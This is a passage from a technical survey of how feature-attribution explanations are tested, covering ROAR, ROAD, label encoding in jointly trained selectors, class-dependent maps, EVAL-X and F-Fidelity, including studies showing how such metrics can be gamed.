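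The method works because neighbouring pixels resemble each other. On CIFAR-10, the correlation is 0.89 for direct neighbours and 0.82 for diagonal ones. The retrained detector had far more trouble telling filled pixels from original ones, although it still did better than it would have with an ideal fill. A generative network hid the holes even better, but it has the drawbacks described earlier. Balasubramanian and Feizi add that if the tester removes a dog's snout, the network may paint a new one.

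Changing the fill gives better evidence of leakage than the masks-only experiment, because the masks stay the same. For integrated gradients with SmoothGrad, the neighbour fill lowered retrained accuracy by 5 to 8 percentage points at every level of removal. With 50% removed, accuracy fell from 75.0% to 67.5%. Some of the earlier accuracy evidently depended on the fixed colour. But 67.5% is still high, and the neighbour fill may not have removed the whole leak. A large hole filled this way becomes a smooth blur, which a network may learn to detect.

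If a pixel is almost predictable from its neighbours, filling it in from them restores much of the information the tester meant to remove. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) criticises the method for not fully removing the pixels. The effect should be strongest for scattered deletions, where every hole has intact neighbours, and weakest in the middle of a solid patch. That would favour explainers with smooth maps. Song and colleagues warn that blurring a heatmap may be enough to improve its score.

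The fill also relies on properties specific to image data, as Park, Seo and colleagues (2024) note in *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*. The columns of a table have no natural neighbours, and the average of two words is not a word, so testers who work with tables or text need another way to hide the mask. Park and colleagues subtract the heatmap from the image instead of deleting pixels, but they found that this can leak too, because the retrained model may recognise traces of the heatmap in what is left. They clean the result with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, which again requires the heavy computation of a generative network.

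### ROAD, the test without retraining

If a fill makes the altered images look nearly normal, the tester may not need to retrain. Rong and colleagues therefore proposed ROAD, short for "remove and debias". It removes pixels in order of their scores, fills the holes using neighbouring pixels, and measures the accuracy of the explained model itself.

To check whether this changes the results, they ranked their eight explainers from best to worst at each level of removal and compared the rankings by Spearman correlation. A value of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order. They repeated the comparison on Food-101.

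| Rankings compared | CIFAR-10, fixed colour | CIFAR-10, neighbour fill | Food 101, fixed colour | Food 101, neighbour fill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal and keep tests, both with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 | −0.26 | 0.26 |
| Removal and keep tests, both without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.32 | −0.03 |
| With and without retraining, removal test | 0.15 | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.81 |
| With and without retraining, keep test | 0.09 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

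The bottom two rows support dropping the retraining. With the neighbour fill, the ranking is nearly the same with or without retraining on both datasets. Agreement between removal and keep tests is less consistent. It rose sharply on CIFAR-10, but on Food 101 it was modest with retraining and absent without it, and ROAD does not retrain. Rong and colleagues say that the Food 101 curves often lie very close together, so small differences can change the ranking. They also doubt that perfect agreement is desirable, since one explainer may be better at finding irrelevant pixels and another at finding relevant ones.

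The choice of fill can reverse a method's ranking. With a fixed colour, integrated gradients with SmoothGrad came last of four methods in the removal test and first in the keep test. With the neighbour fill, it came first in both. SmoothGrad's poor result in the original ROAR study may therefore have been partly an effect of the grey fill. Its better result with the neighbour fill does not establish that it is faithful, because that fill may favour smooth maps.

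The explained model and the retrained models can rank explainers the same way but differ in accuracy. For integrated gradients with SmoothGrad in the removal test, the explained model reached 67.7% accuracy at 10% removal and the retrained models reached 69.7%. At 50% removal the figures were 45.6% and 67.5%, and at 90% the gap was 36 points. When much of the picture is missing, the filled images still differ from those the explained model was trained on. A ROAD curve can show which explainer did better, but its height at high removal levels does not measure how much information is left.

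The saving in time is large. Rong and colleagues report these running times for one explainer on CIFAR-10:

| Fill | With retraining | Without retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed colour | 3,903 s (ROAR) | 18 s |
| Neighbours | 4,686 s | 33 s (ROAD) |
| Generative network | 6,421 s | 35 s |

A test without retraining also needs attributions only for the test images, which saves a lot of time when the explainer is slow. It measures the explained model itself rather than a retrained one that may have learned something else. The explained model has had no chance to learn which mask patterns go with which class, although the sunglasses example shows that it can still recognize a class from the outline of a mask.

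Rankings from ROAD don't transfer well from one model and dataset to another. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* used ROAD to rank eight explainers on two models, a ResNet-18 for satellite scenes and an Inception-v4 for Food 101, with both removal orders. None of the correlations among the four rankings reached 0.8, the paper's threshold for strong agreement. Someone choosing an explainer for a particular model should run ROAD on that model rather than rely on a published ranking.

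### When the fill differs from the explainer's baseline

Many explainers define a feature's importance relative to a baseline that represents the feature's absence. Integrated gradients, for example, multiplies each pixel's averaged gradient by the difference between the pixel and its baseline value, so a black pixel always scores zero when the baseline is black. Cai and colleagues object that a test can be biased if it replaces removed pixels with something other than the baseline, because the baseline is needed to interpret the scores.

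In an image of a white dog with a black nose, integrated gradients with a black baseline gives the nose a score of zero, because replacing black with black changes nothing. Filling in the nose from neighbouring pixels would turn it white, and the model's confidence might collapse. The explanation would then score badly because it measures the effect of turning pixels black, while the test measures the effect of replacing them with neighbouring colours.

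The baseline affects the score. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* tested integrated gradients on ImageNet by adding and deleting pixels without retraining. The score was 0.16 with a black baseline, 0.27 with the mean colour and 0.30 with a blurred copy of the image.

The objection doesn't justify going back to black or grey holes in a retrained test, because they bring back the leak and match the baseline of only some explainers. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation have no baseline, so no single fill can suit every method in a comparison. And someone who wants to know whether the nose mattered to the model has reason to be dissatisfied with a score of zero, however the explainer defines zero. The objection does limit what a bad score means. It is evidence against an explainer together with its baseline, and the same explainer might do better with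 another baseline. A blurred copy of the image seems a sensible baseline for use with ROAD, since the neighbour fill also produces something like a blur.

### ROAD in recent papers

The name ROAD does not always refer to the same test. Park and colleagues and Song and colleagues use it for ROAR with the neighbour fill, including retraining. In 2025, Cai and colleagues also described ROAD as an improvement to the retraining protocol and wrote that the computational demands of retraining remained unaddressed, although ROAD as originally defined requires no retraining. Readers of a ROAD score should first check whether the test involved retraining.

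Papers from 2026 mostly use ROAD, which takes less compute, often as a second check. *Spectral-Spatial Interpretation* (2026) ran it in both removal orders on satellite images of burn scars, alongside ordinary deletion tests, and the paper's own explainer ranked first of nine in both orders. The paper describes ROAD as reducing some artefacts of feature removal but not eliminating every distribution shift, which fits the evidence.

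Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, combine the two removal orders into one score. They remove 20, 40, 60 and 80% of the pixels. At each level, they take the model's confidence after removing the least relevant pixels, minus its confidence after removing the most relevant, and then average the four differences. A higher score is better. Random and nearly uniform heatmaps, some of which had fooled older measures, got low scores. But the score depends only on the order of the pixels, so it stayed at 0.71 when the researchers raised every value in a heatmap to the power of 1/8, which makes faint regions look strong. They therefore combine ROAD with two measures that respond to the size of the values.

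*H-Sets* (2026) chose ROAD because ROAR requires retraining, which takes a lot of computation, and ordinary deletion causes distribution shift. It ran only the removal order, stating that both orders give the same results. The original figures don't support this, since the correlation between the two orders was 0.58 on CIFAR-10 and −0.03 on Food 101. In the ROAD results of *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, on ImageNet with a ResNet-18, one of the ten explainers ranked fourth when the most relevant pixels were removed first and last when the least relevant were removed first.

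That paper presents ROAD as a check that accounts for leakage, but reports using a "fixed imputer". If this means a fixed colour, the test lacked the only part of ROAD meant to hide the mask. The paper also mentions random noise in the imputer, so "fixed" may mean only that every explainer got the same fill. Anyone who reports a ROAD score should state the fill rule, the removal orders and whether a new model was trained, because each can change the ranking.

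## Explanations that carry the prediction in their choice of features

An object-shaped mask reveals the class by accident. An explainer can also reveal it by classifying the input and then highlighting features in a pattern that encodes the class. A model trained on the highlighted features will predict well, even if their values have nothing to do with the label. Ordinary training can produce such a code without anyone designing it.

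### Training the explainer together with its judge

Explainers such as LIME start from scratch on every input, which is slow. *Learning to Explain* (2018) introduced L2X, which instead trains one network, the selector, to pick the important features of any input in a single pass. Training happens only once, so it takes up a smaller share of the total time as the number of inputs grows. In film reviews, L2X picks out key words.

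To give the selector a score to learn from, L2X trains a second network alongside it, the predictor, which receives only the selected features and tries to match the explained model's output (*Explaining by Removing*, 2020). L2X replaces the other features with zeros (*Explainability as statistical inference*, 2022). It fixes the number of selected features in advance, while INVASE, a closely related method, lets the number vary and adds a penalty for each selected feature.

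Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, treat both methods as ways of maximising the average, over all inputs, of

log q(y | m(x, s)) − λR(s).

Here x is the input and y is the answer to predict. The mask s has a 1 for every selected feature, and m(x, s) is the input with all other features hidden. q is the probability that the predictor assigns to the right answer. R(s) grows with the number of selected features, and λ sets how heavily each one is penalized. A high value appears to show that a few features are enough to predict the answer.

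Training adjusts the selector and the predictor to raise the same score. The selector has access to the whole input, so it can work out the answer and encode it in its choice of mask. The predictor trains on those masks, so it can learn which mask goes with which answer. This makes the procedure circular, because the predictor is supposed to measure whether the selected features are informative, but it has learned to read the answer from the mask.

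L2X is meant to find the features that share the most mutual information with the answer. *Explaining by Removing* states that this interpretation holds only if the predictor outputs the probability of the answer given the selected values. A jointly trained predictor doesn't meet this condition, because it learns the probability given both those values and the fact that the selector chose them.

Jethani and colleagues point out that ROAR's retrained model, like the predictor, can learn to infer the prediction from which features the explainer chose. The explainer no longer changes during retraining, but a fixed code between feature choices and predictions is just as easy to learn as a changing one.

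### A code for ten digits

Each MNIST picture shows a handwritten digit and has 784 pixels. Suppose that hidden pixels get a marker value that no real pixel has, and that the top row of every picture is black. The selector classifies the digit and reveals one pixel of the top row: the first for a 0, the second for a 1, and so on to the tenth for a 9. For a picture of a 3, the predictor receives 783 markers and one black pixel in the fourth position, and it outputs "3".

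The revealed pixel is black in every picture, so its value carries no information. Its position carries all log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits needed to name a digit. The predictor is exactly as accurate as the selector. (If hidden pixels were also black, the ten masks would look identical, and the selector would have to reveal pixels with ink on them.)

Something close to this happens in practice. When Jethani and colleagues had L2X select a single pixel per picture, its predictor classified 96.0% of digits correctly, compared with 97.8% for a network that received the whole picture.

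They also proved that joint training favours such codes. If the input fully determines the label, there are no more classes than features, and the penalty rises with every feature selected, then the best solution selects at most one feature per input. With D features, D + 1 masks reveal at most one feature, which is enough to give every class its own mask. The selector can compute the class and send that class's mask, and the predictor can look up the class from the mask. Predictions are then perfect, so revealing more features would only add to the penalty.

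A similar argument applies when labels are uncertain. Each mask then stands for a list of class probabilities, such as 70% for the digit 4 and 30% for the digit 9. Revealing at most two of 784 pixels allows 307,721 different masks, so the selector can encode the probabilities fairly precisely.

The lemma describes the optimal solution, which training may not reach. On MNIST, INVASE selected largely the same pixels for every digit, which Jethani and colleagues attribute to poor optimisation in high dimensions. A jointly trained method that they built for comparison revealed few or no pixels for 1s and 7s, since an empty mask can also encode a class. A jointly trained explainer may therefore look reasonable only because training did not find the solution that encodes the prediction in the choice of features.

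### Features that only decide which branch applies

A selector can also reveal relevant features while hiding the one that made them relevant. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting death among patients with chest pain. Images of the heart are informative if troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, is abnormal, but if it is normal, the pain may have another cause and a chest X-ray may be more informative. Troponin matters for every patient, but joint training does not favor including it, because the predictor can infer that troponin was abnormal when the selector reveals the heart images.

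Their second lemma generalizes this. Suppose a decision tree generates the label, and each leaf uses a different set of features. One selector reveals every feature on the path to the leaf, and another reveals only the features used at the leaf. The predictor does equally well with both, because the revealed set identifies the leaf. The second selector has a smaller penalty, so training favors it, and the explanation omits the features that only direct the branching.

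The researchers checked this on three artificial datasets in which the sign of an eleventh feature decides which of two formulas produces the label. Under the lemma, neither L2X nor INVASE should ever select that feature, but L2X selected it for 24 to 62% of inputs, depending on the dataset, and INVASE for 38 to 47%. The researchers attribute these selections to incomplete training in INVASE and to L2X's fixed quota of features, which can leave room for an extra one.

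*Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) gives an account that fits INVASE's rates better. It applies to any "switch feature", one that matters only through the range its value falls in, such as a temperature that decides which drinks drive a café's profit. The selector can hide the temperature on warm days and reveal it on cold ones, and the predictor learns to read a hidden temperature as "warm". This works even if the leaves all use the same features. The selector can then omit the switch as often as its most common range occurs, which is half the time in the artificial datasets. In the paper's own runs, INVASE found the switch about 51% of the time and L2X about 58%. INVASE found 83 to 90% of all relevant features, and correcting its errors on the switch alone would have raised this to over 99%.

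### A definition of encoding

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, define encoding in a way that covers both kinds of code. Imagine two people predicting the label. One knows only the values of certain features. The other also knows that the explainer chose to highlight exactly those features. If the second person would give different probabilities, the explanation is encoding:

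P(y | x_v = a, E_v = 1) ≠ P(y | x_v = a).

Here, y is the label, v is a particular set of features, x_v denotes the values of those features in the input, and a denotes the specific values observed. E_v is 1 if the explainer selects exactly the set v for this input and 0 otherwise. An explainer encodes if the inequality holds for explanations that it produces with probability above zero. Puli and colleagues state this condition as a conditional dependence, meaning that the label still depends on E_v when x_v is known.

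As an example of encoding, take three features, x₁, x₂ and x₃, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. When x₃ = 1, the label equals x₁ with probability 0.9. When x₃ = 0, it equals x₂ with probability 0.9. The explainer highlights x₁ if x₃ = 1 and x₂ if x₃ = 0, and never shows x₃. Suppose it highlights x₁, with the value 1. Someone who knows only that x₁ = 1 should give label 1 a probability of 0.7, the average of 0.9 (if x₃ = 1) and 0.5 (if x₃ = 0). Someone who also knows that the explainer chose x₁ can infer that x₃ = 1 and should instead say 0.9.

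Suppose the explainer also highlights x₃, so it shows either x₁ and x₃ or x₂ and x₃. If it shows x₁ = 1 and x₃ = 1, the values alone give label 1 a probability of 0.9. The explainer always selects this pair when x₃ = 1, so knowing which pair it chose adds no information about the label, and the explanation does not encode.

Encoding requires that the highlighted values don't fully determine which features the explainer chooses, and that the choice gives information about the label. If the explainer chose between x₁ and x₂ based on a fourth feature that was pure noise, its choice would be unpredictable but would give no information about the label.

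Explanations that don't encode have a property that Puli and colleagues call "what you see is what you get". The highlighted values alone predict the label exactly as well as the whole explanation, which includes the choice of features. No hidden feature that helps predict the label affects that choice. With the encoding explainer, by contrast, a user comparing two inputs that both have x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1 sees the highlight move from one feature to the other for no visible reason.

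An explanation can avoid encoding and still be useless. For example, an explainer that always highlights x₃ doesn't encode, but x₃ alone gives no information about the label. The definition also doesn't specify whether y is the explained model's output or the label in the data. A test of faithfulness should use the model's output, since using the label would answer a different question.

ROAR doesn't distinguish between the two explainers in this example. Removing the features chosen by the encoding explainer leaves only x₃ and an irrelevant feature, and a retrained model can do no better than chance. Removing x₃ too doesn't change the accuracy. Puli and colleagues prove that the encoding explanation gets the best possible ROAR score. They found the same on pictures in which a coloured patch decides which of two animal photographs sets the label. The retrained network's loss was 0.69, the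 level of a coin toss, whether the explanation included the colour or hid it. An explanation that encoded the answer by position scored worse, with a loss of only 0.51. The one-pixel digit code, like the explainer that blanks out the top or bottom of a picture, would fail a removal test but do very well in a keep test.

Even without joint training, language models can encode a prediction in their choice of features. Puli and colleagues asked Llama 3 to judge the sentiment of short film reviews and list every word it had relied on. Each review used one adjective for the writer's day and another for the film, and a closing sentence either told the reader to swap the two or left them unchanged. In over 70% of cases, the model listed the adjective that applied to the film but not the closing sentence that determined this.

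### Repairs to the selector's training

The most direct fix is to train the predictor without the selector's masks. Jethani and colleagues' REAL-X trains it on random masks instead, so it has no code to learn. Their test for explanations, EVAL-X, uses the same idea. On their artificial datasets, REAL-X selected the branching feature for every input.

REAL-X's selector still has access to the whole input, so it can pick whichever features happen to suggest the right answer. When Puli and colleagues limited REAL-X to a single feature or picture patch, its explanations left out the branching feature on at least 80% of inputs in a simulation and on all the animal pictures.

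Ellinson and colleagues kept joint training but replaced each hidden value with one drawn at random from that feature's values elsewhere in the data, so the predictor couldn't easily detect which features were hidden. Their method typically found the switch on every input, and still found it over 99% of the time when the features were strongly correlated. They argue that leakage becomes impossible if the replacements also fit the remaining features. This seems too strong, because they treat the set of kept features as fixed, but a selector chooses it based on the input.

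Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning*, restrict the selector itself. Their "label leakage" is close to encoding. They add "feature leakage", in which the choice of features reveals the values of hidden features, even irrelevant ones. They prove that a selector avoids both exactly when its probability of choosing a set of features depends only on the values in that set.

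To test existing methods, they built a problem with ten binary features and closely approximated the best accuracy that any selector could reach without leaking. L2X, INVASE, REAL-X and TabNet, a network for tabular data, all exceeded that limit. TabNet predicted the label perfectly from two features, although the label depends on all ten and the values of two can't determine it. This is strong evidence of leaking even though the limit is approximate.

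The paper's own method reveals features step by step and bases each decision only on what it has already revealed. This prevents leaks, but the method must choose the first feature without seeing any of the input. If every combination of values can occur, a selector that doesn't leak and may show only one feature can't base its choice on the input. This is a serious limitation for anyone who wants very short explanations. When allowed to show more features, the method found the switch on every input of the artificial datasets and predicted at least as well as the other four methods.

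### Maps computed for a chosen class

Most attribution methods have no trained selector, but the tester still has to choose which class to explain. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, call a method class-dependent if its scores change with that choice. LIME, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and SHAP (which estimates Shapley values) are all class-dependent.

These methods give high scores to features that raise the probability of the chosen class and low scores to features that reduce it. A test that keeps only the top-ranked features therefore drops the evidence against the class first, which makes the class look more likely than it should. In an example from Jethani and colleagues (2023), a hospital note contains the phrase "denies chest pain", and the chance of readmission given the whole note is 55%. Without the word "denies", the chance might appear to be 80%.

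With two classes, ranking features by absolute value can remove the problem for gradients and Shapley values, because the scores for one class's probability are the negatives of the scores for the other's. With more classes, the rankings still differ from class to class.

### Why true-label maps spoil a retraining test

The damage is greatest when the chosen class is the true label, since the map then depends on the label that the model is tested on predicting. Jethani and colleagues prove that such a map can make the highlighted features predict the label better than all the features together. In their proof, x₁ lies anywhere between 0 and 1, x₂ is always ½, and the label is 1 with probability (x₁ + x₂)/2. The explainer highlights x₁ when it supports the true label and the uninformative x₂ when it doesn't. The highlighted feature then predicts the label at least as well as the full input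 does, and sometimes better. If x₁ = 0.2 and the true label is 1, the full input gives that label a probability of 35%, but x₂ alone gives it 50%. If x₁ = 0.8 and the true label is still 1, x₁ alone gives it 65%, the same as the full input.

Retraining makes this worse, because the new model can learn the explainer's rule. In a keep test, x₁ appears only when it points to the true label, so the model can trust it completely. A removal test leaves x₁ in place only when it points the wrong way, so the model can learn to answer the opposite. The best possible accuracies for this example are:

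| What the model trains and is tested on | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Both features | 62.5% |
| Only the highlighted feature (keep test) | 81.3% |
| Only the other feature (removal test) | 68.8% |

Both retrained models beat the limit set by the data because the maps leaked the test labels into the test inputs. Therefore, neither model's score measures how informative the features are.

A tester should therefore compute the test-set maps without the labels, for example by explaining the class that the explained model predicts. Such a map depends only on the input. Jethani and colleagues prove that it can't, on average, make the label more predictable than the full input does, because processing an input can't add information about its label.

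The map can still encode the prediction, so a retrained model may come close to the explained model's accuracy by inferring the predicted class from the masks. The explained model has usually learned its training labels well, so its predicted class on the training set is nearly always the true label. The new model therefore learns to rely on the class encoded in the masks, which matches the true label less often on the test set.

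Maps for the predicted class can also mislead people about individual cases. If a model puts a patient's risk of death at 52%, a doctor who reads only the highlighted parts of the notes may miss the evidence for survival.

### What the clinical experiments found

Jethani and colleagues tested ten attribution methods, seven of them class-dependent, on three kinds of medical data: electrocardiograms showing a conduction fault, retinal photographs graded for diabetic eye disease, and discharge notes used to predict readmission within 30 days. They kept a growing share of the top-ranked features and scored the results with a model trained on randomly masked inputs, so that it couldn't learn how any one explainer encodes the prediction in its choice of features.

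On all three datasets, when the maps were for the true label, the scoring model predicted that label better from subsets of features chosen by many of the class-dependent methods than from all the features. Leakage may be the cause, but the scoring model may also have been more accurate on small subsets. To separate the two, the researchers looked at methods that cannot leak the label on average. These occasionally exceeded the full-input score too, which must be due to estimation error, but by less than the class-dependent methods did. Leakage therefore seems to account for most of the excess.

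### Attribution that follows the whole prediction

The methods used for that comparison are "distribution-aware". They ask how closely the prediction from a set of features matches the full prediction across all classes. SHAP-KL, for example, gives a set s the value

v(s) = −D(P(y | x) ‖ P(y | x_s)),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the gap between two sets of probabilities that is zero when they are equal. It then divides this value among the features by the Shapley rule. Suppose the full note implies a 55% chance of readmission, one set of words implies 80% and another 57%. A method that explains "readmission" prefers the first set. SHAP-KL prefers the second, since its divergence is about 0.001 and that of the first set is about 0.16.

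Jethani and colleagues score a ranking by the log-likelihood of the true label, averaged over all subset sizes. They prove that the best ranking by this measure is distribution-aware if the explainer has no access to the labels. In tests where the class-dependent methods explained the predicted class, the distribution-aware methods did better on average for heart traces and retinal photographs but worse for discharge notes. On the photographs, the best distribution-aware method scored −1.400 (closer to zero is better), integrated gradients scored −1.443, and REAL-X, which is also distribution-aware, scored −1.879. The researchers note that the existing methods don't optimise the measure directly.

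A distribution-aware explainer can still encode a prediction in its choice of features. REAL-X is distribution-aware, yet it left out the branching feature when it could select only one feature. Distribution-awareness guarantees only that the highlighted values won't, on average, predict the label better than the full input does.

Class-dependent maps are still useful when the question concerns one class. A chemist who wants to know which parts of a molecule stop bacteria from growing can compute the map for that outcome on every molecule. Because the class is always the same, the choice of class reveals nothing about a molecule's label.

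## Judging explanations with a model trained on random masks

In 2021, Jethani and colleagues proposed training the scoring model beforehand on random masks, to keep it from learning an explainer's code. Such a model is called an evaluator model, and theirs is EVAL-X. One evaluator can score any number of explainers, so the method also takes much less computation than ROAR.

### A coin flip for every feature

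To train EVAL-X, the tester flips a fair coin for each feature of each training input, hides the features that come up tails, and adjusts the network to predict the label from the rest. Training maximises the average of

log q(y | m(x, r)), where each rᵢ is 1 with probability ½ and 0 otherwise.

As before, m(x, r) is the input x with everything outside the mask r hidden, and q is the probability that the network assigns to the right answer y. L2X and INVASE train their predictors on a similar formula, but their selectors compute the mask from the input. Here the mask is independent of the input and the label, so the pattern of hidden features carries no information about the class. Jethani and colleagues prove that the objective is optimized when the network outputs P(y | x_r), the probability of each label given only the revealed values.

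To score an explanation, the tester gives EVAL-X the highlighted values, hides everything else, and records EVAL-X's accuracy or the log-probability it assigns to the right answer. In the one-pixel digit code, a visible black pixel in the fourth position of the top row means "3". During EVAL-X's training, that pixel was always black and was visible in about half the pictures of every digit, so seeing it doesn't help EVAL-X identify the digit.

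In these experiments y was the label in the data, whereas a test of faithfulness would use the explained model's output.

### Results on digits and chest X-rays

Jethani and colleagues compared L2X, INVASE and their own REAL-X with BASE-X, a jointly trained control that uses REAL-X's optimisation procedure. For each method, they chose the setting that selected the fewest features while keeping the method's own predictor within 5% of the accuracy of a network trained on whole images. The table gives accuracy (%) for each method's own predictor and for EVAL-X.

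| Method | Digits, own predictor | Digits, EVAL-X | X-rays, own predictor | X-rays, EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | 93.8 | 86.7 | 75.0 | 70.3 |
| L2X | 96.0 | 11.4 | 75.0 | 54.0 |
| INVASE | 93.1 | 50.3 | 74.3 | 52.3 |
| BASE-X | 92.8 | 56.9 | 74.3 | 51.7 |
| Whole image | 97.8 | – | 78.0 | – |

L2X, which revealed one pixel per digit, had the best predictor of the four methods but the worst EVAL-X score. That score, 11.4%, is what a classifier would get by labeling every test picture "1".

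The X-ray task was to recognise an enlarged heart, which doctors diagnose by comparing the width of the heart with that of the chest. About half of the 5,600 images showed one. Under EVAL-X, the accuracy of the three jointly trained methods fell almost to chance. The test set had only 300 images, so each accuracy has a standard error of about 3 points. The differences among those three methods are therefore meaningless, but REAL-X's lead is much too large to be sampling error.

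REAL-X has an advantage in this comparison because its selector was optimised against a predictor trained in the same way as EVAL-X. The researchers therefore asked two radiologists to rank the four methods on 50 X-rays by whether the selected parts were enough for a diagnosis. The average ranks were 1.08 for REAL-X, 2.29 for BASE-X, 2.85 for INVASE and 3.57 for L2X. These rankings are good independent evidence that REAL-X selected medically useful regions, but they provide little evidence about faithfulness to a model, for the reasons Jacovi and Goldberg gave against human ratings.

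EVAL-X was much less sensitive to a missing branching feature. On the first artificial dataset, its accuracy was 68.6% on REAL-X's selections, which always included that feature, and 68.4% on L2X's, which usually left it out.

### Masks that coin flips almost never produce

A digit has 784 pixels, so a fair coin keeps 392 of them on average, with a standard deviation of 14. A mask that keeps 50 pixels is 24 standard deviations below the average, so none will have appeared in EVAL-X's training. The proof covers all masks, but a real network has to extrapolate to the sparse ones. This brings back distribution shift, the problem retraining was supposed to solve. L2X's collapse is still convincing because a background pixel is uninformative, but INVASE's 50.3% is harder to interpret because some of the drop could be due to the evaluator's error.

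Jethani and colleagues checked EVAL-X on artificial datasets with 11 features. Because there were only 2,048 possible sets of revealed features, they could train a separate model for each set and compare the results with EVAL-X's. EVAL-X slightly underestimated performance but preserved the trend. This check is not feasible on images, which have too many possible sets of features.

A tester can reduce the problem by choosing the number of features to keep uniformly at random, then choosing that many features at random. This way, the evaluator trains on small sets much more often, and the masks still can't carry a code because they don't depend on the input.

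### Removing only as much as the model has met in training

*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the test masks as well as the training. It fine-tunes the explained model once, on inputs with randomly chosen features removed, up to a fixed share β of the input. The fine-tuning uses no explanations, so the same model can score every explainer.

The test scores an explainer by deleting a random part of its top s features and measuring the fall in accuracy. It never deletes more than a share β of the whole input. Suppose an input has 1,000 features, β is 10%, and the rule is to delete half of the explanation. An explanation of 100 features loses 50, and one of 400 loses 100 instead of 200 because of the cap β. A second score, which corresponds to the keep test, comes from deleting part of the features outside the explanation under the same cap.

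The cap makes the test masks remove a similar amount of the input to the training masks, but fine-tuning spreads the deletions over the whole input, while the test concentrates them in the regions the explainer selects. Deleting a random part of a region should at least blur its outline, making it harder for the model to recognise a class from the region's shape.

Zheng and colleagues checked the method on explainers whose correct order they knew. They took an established explainer and replaced increasing amounts of its output with noise, usually in steps of 20% from none to all, so each step should make the explanation worse. The table shows how well each removal test recovered this order, as a Spearman correlation over all explanation sizes from 5 to 95%. It reverses the paper's signs, so that 1 is the correct order and −1 the exact reverse. R-Fidelity uses random partial deletion without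 fine-tuning. GradCAM produces coarse heatmaps from a network's late layers.

| Data and starting explainer | Plain deletion | ROAR | R-Fidelity | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 photographs, SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs, GradCAM | −0.81 | −0.99 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| Tiny-ImageNet photographs, SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.69 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
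| Tiny-ImageNet photographs, GradCAM | 0.97 | −0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

F-Fidelity did best or tied for best in every row. But R-Fidelity matched it in three of the four rows, so most of the improvement seems to come from deleting only part of the explanation rather than from fine-tuning. Fine-tuning made a clear difference for GradCAM on CIFAR-100. It also helped on sensor readings from a boiler, where the keep-test correlation was 0.86 with F-Fidelity, 0.53 with R-Fidelity and 0.36 with ROAR. On the photographs, all four methods recovered the order perfectly in the keep test.

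ROAR's −0.99 means it rated noisier versions of GradCAM as better explanations. Leakage through GradCAM's compact patches may have contributed, but it can't be the whole cause, because plain deletion, which involves no retraining, also got the order mostly wrong.

For text, plain deletion recovered the order as well as the more elaborate tests did, on both film-review sentences and yes-or-no questions. Zheng and colleagues advise testers to measure the model's accuracy on randomly masked inputs first, and to use plain deletion if accuracy doesn't drop much. This advice is sensible, but the experiment used large steps of 20% noise, so it doesn't show that any of these tests can separate two good explainers whose quality differs only a little.

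F-Fidelity can also suggest how many features matter. Suppose that 150 of the 1,000 features in the example matter equally, the rest hardly matter, and the explainer ranks them correctly. Up to s = 150, enlarging the explanation deletes more of the important features, so the fall in accuracy grows. Past s = 200, the cap holds the number of deletions at 100, and a growing share of them are of unimportant features, so the fall shrinks. The turning point indicates the size of the important group. Zheng and colleagues prove a version of this for explainers based on Shapley values, assuming that features fall into distinct tiers of influence, which real images may not have.

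### Word lists that pass EVAL-X

A developer can rig tests that query the explained model, which gives a separate evaluator another advantage. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) wrapped a film-review classifier in a detector that recognises whether an input is a whole review, an explanation alone, or a review with its explanation removed. The wrapper returns the classifier's normal output for whole reviews and whatever confidence gives the best score for the other two. The predictions and explanations for whole reviews stayed the same, but one explainer's comprehensiveness score rose from 0.18 to 0.89. With the wrapper, even randomly chosen words scored 0.65, higher than the 0.38 that LIME scored without it.

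This trick doesn't work on EVAL-X, because its score doesn't depend on how the explained model treats altered inputs, so Hsia and colleagues attacked it through the explanations. They built two explainers that use the classifier's answer but no other information about how it works. They counted an explainer as detected if EVAL-X's accuracy was more than 10% below the classifier's accuracy, which was usually 92.5%.

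The first explainer uses word counts from the training set. For each word, it compares how often the word occurs in reviews with the predicted label and in reviews with the other label. It then highlights the words in the current review that are most strongly associated with the predicted label. EVAL-X's accuracy was 61.5% with one highlighted word and 77.6% with five, so the explainer failed the rule in both cases. It passed with ten words, where accuracy was 83.7%. With 100 words, accuracy was 92.4%.

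The second explainer uses the evaluator to choose what to highlight. Anyone with EVAL-X's weights can search a review for a single word that makes EVAL-X output the classifier's prediction, and highlight that word. EVAL-X then agrees with the classifier whenever such a word exists. An attacker without the weights can train substitutes, since the training recipe is simple and uses the classifier's own data. Hsia and colleagues trained four substitutes and chose words by majority vote. Explanations of 10 words scored 80.0% and failed, those of 50 words scored 83.0% and just passed, and those of 100 words scored 91.0%.

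In the first attack, EVAL-X is right that "awful" and "dull" predict a negative review. The explainer is at fault because it leaves out evidence for a positive review and would highlight the same words for any classifier that gave the same answer. A good EVAL-X score therefore shows that the highlighted values predict the answer, but not that the explained model used them. The second attack is more damaging to EVAL-X itself, since it can succeed by finding words on which EVAL-X is wrong.

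### Weak and strong detection

Puli and colleagues define two standards for how reliably a test's score detects encoding. A test is a weak detector if the explanations with the best possible score never encode. It is a strong detector if every explanation that doesn't encode scores higher than every one that does. ROAR is neither, since an encoding explanation can get its best score.

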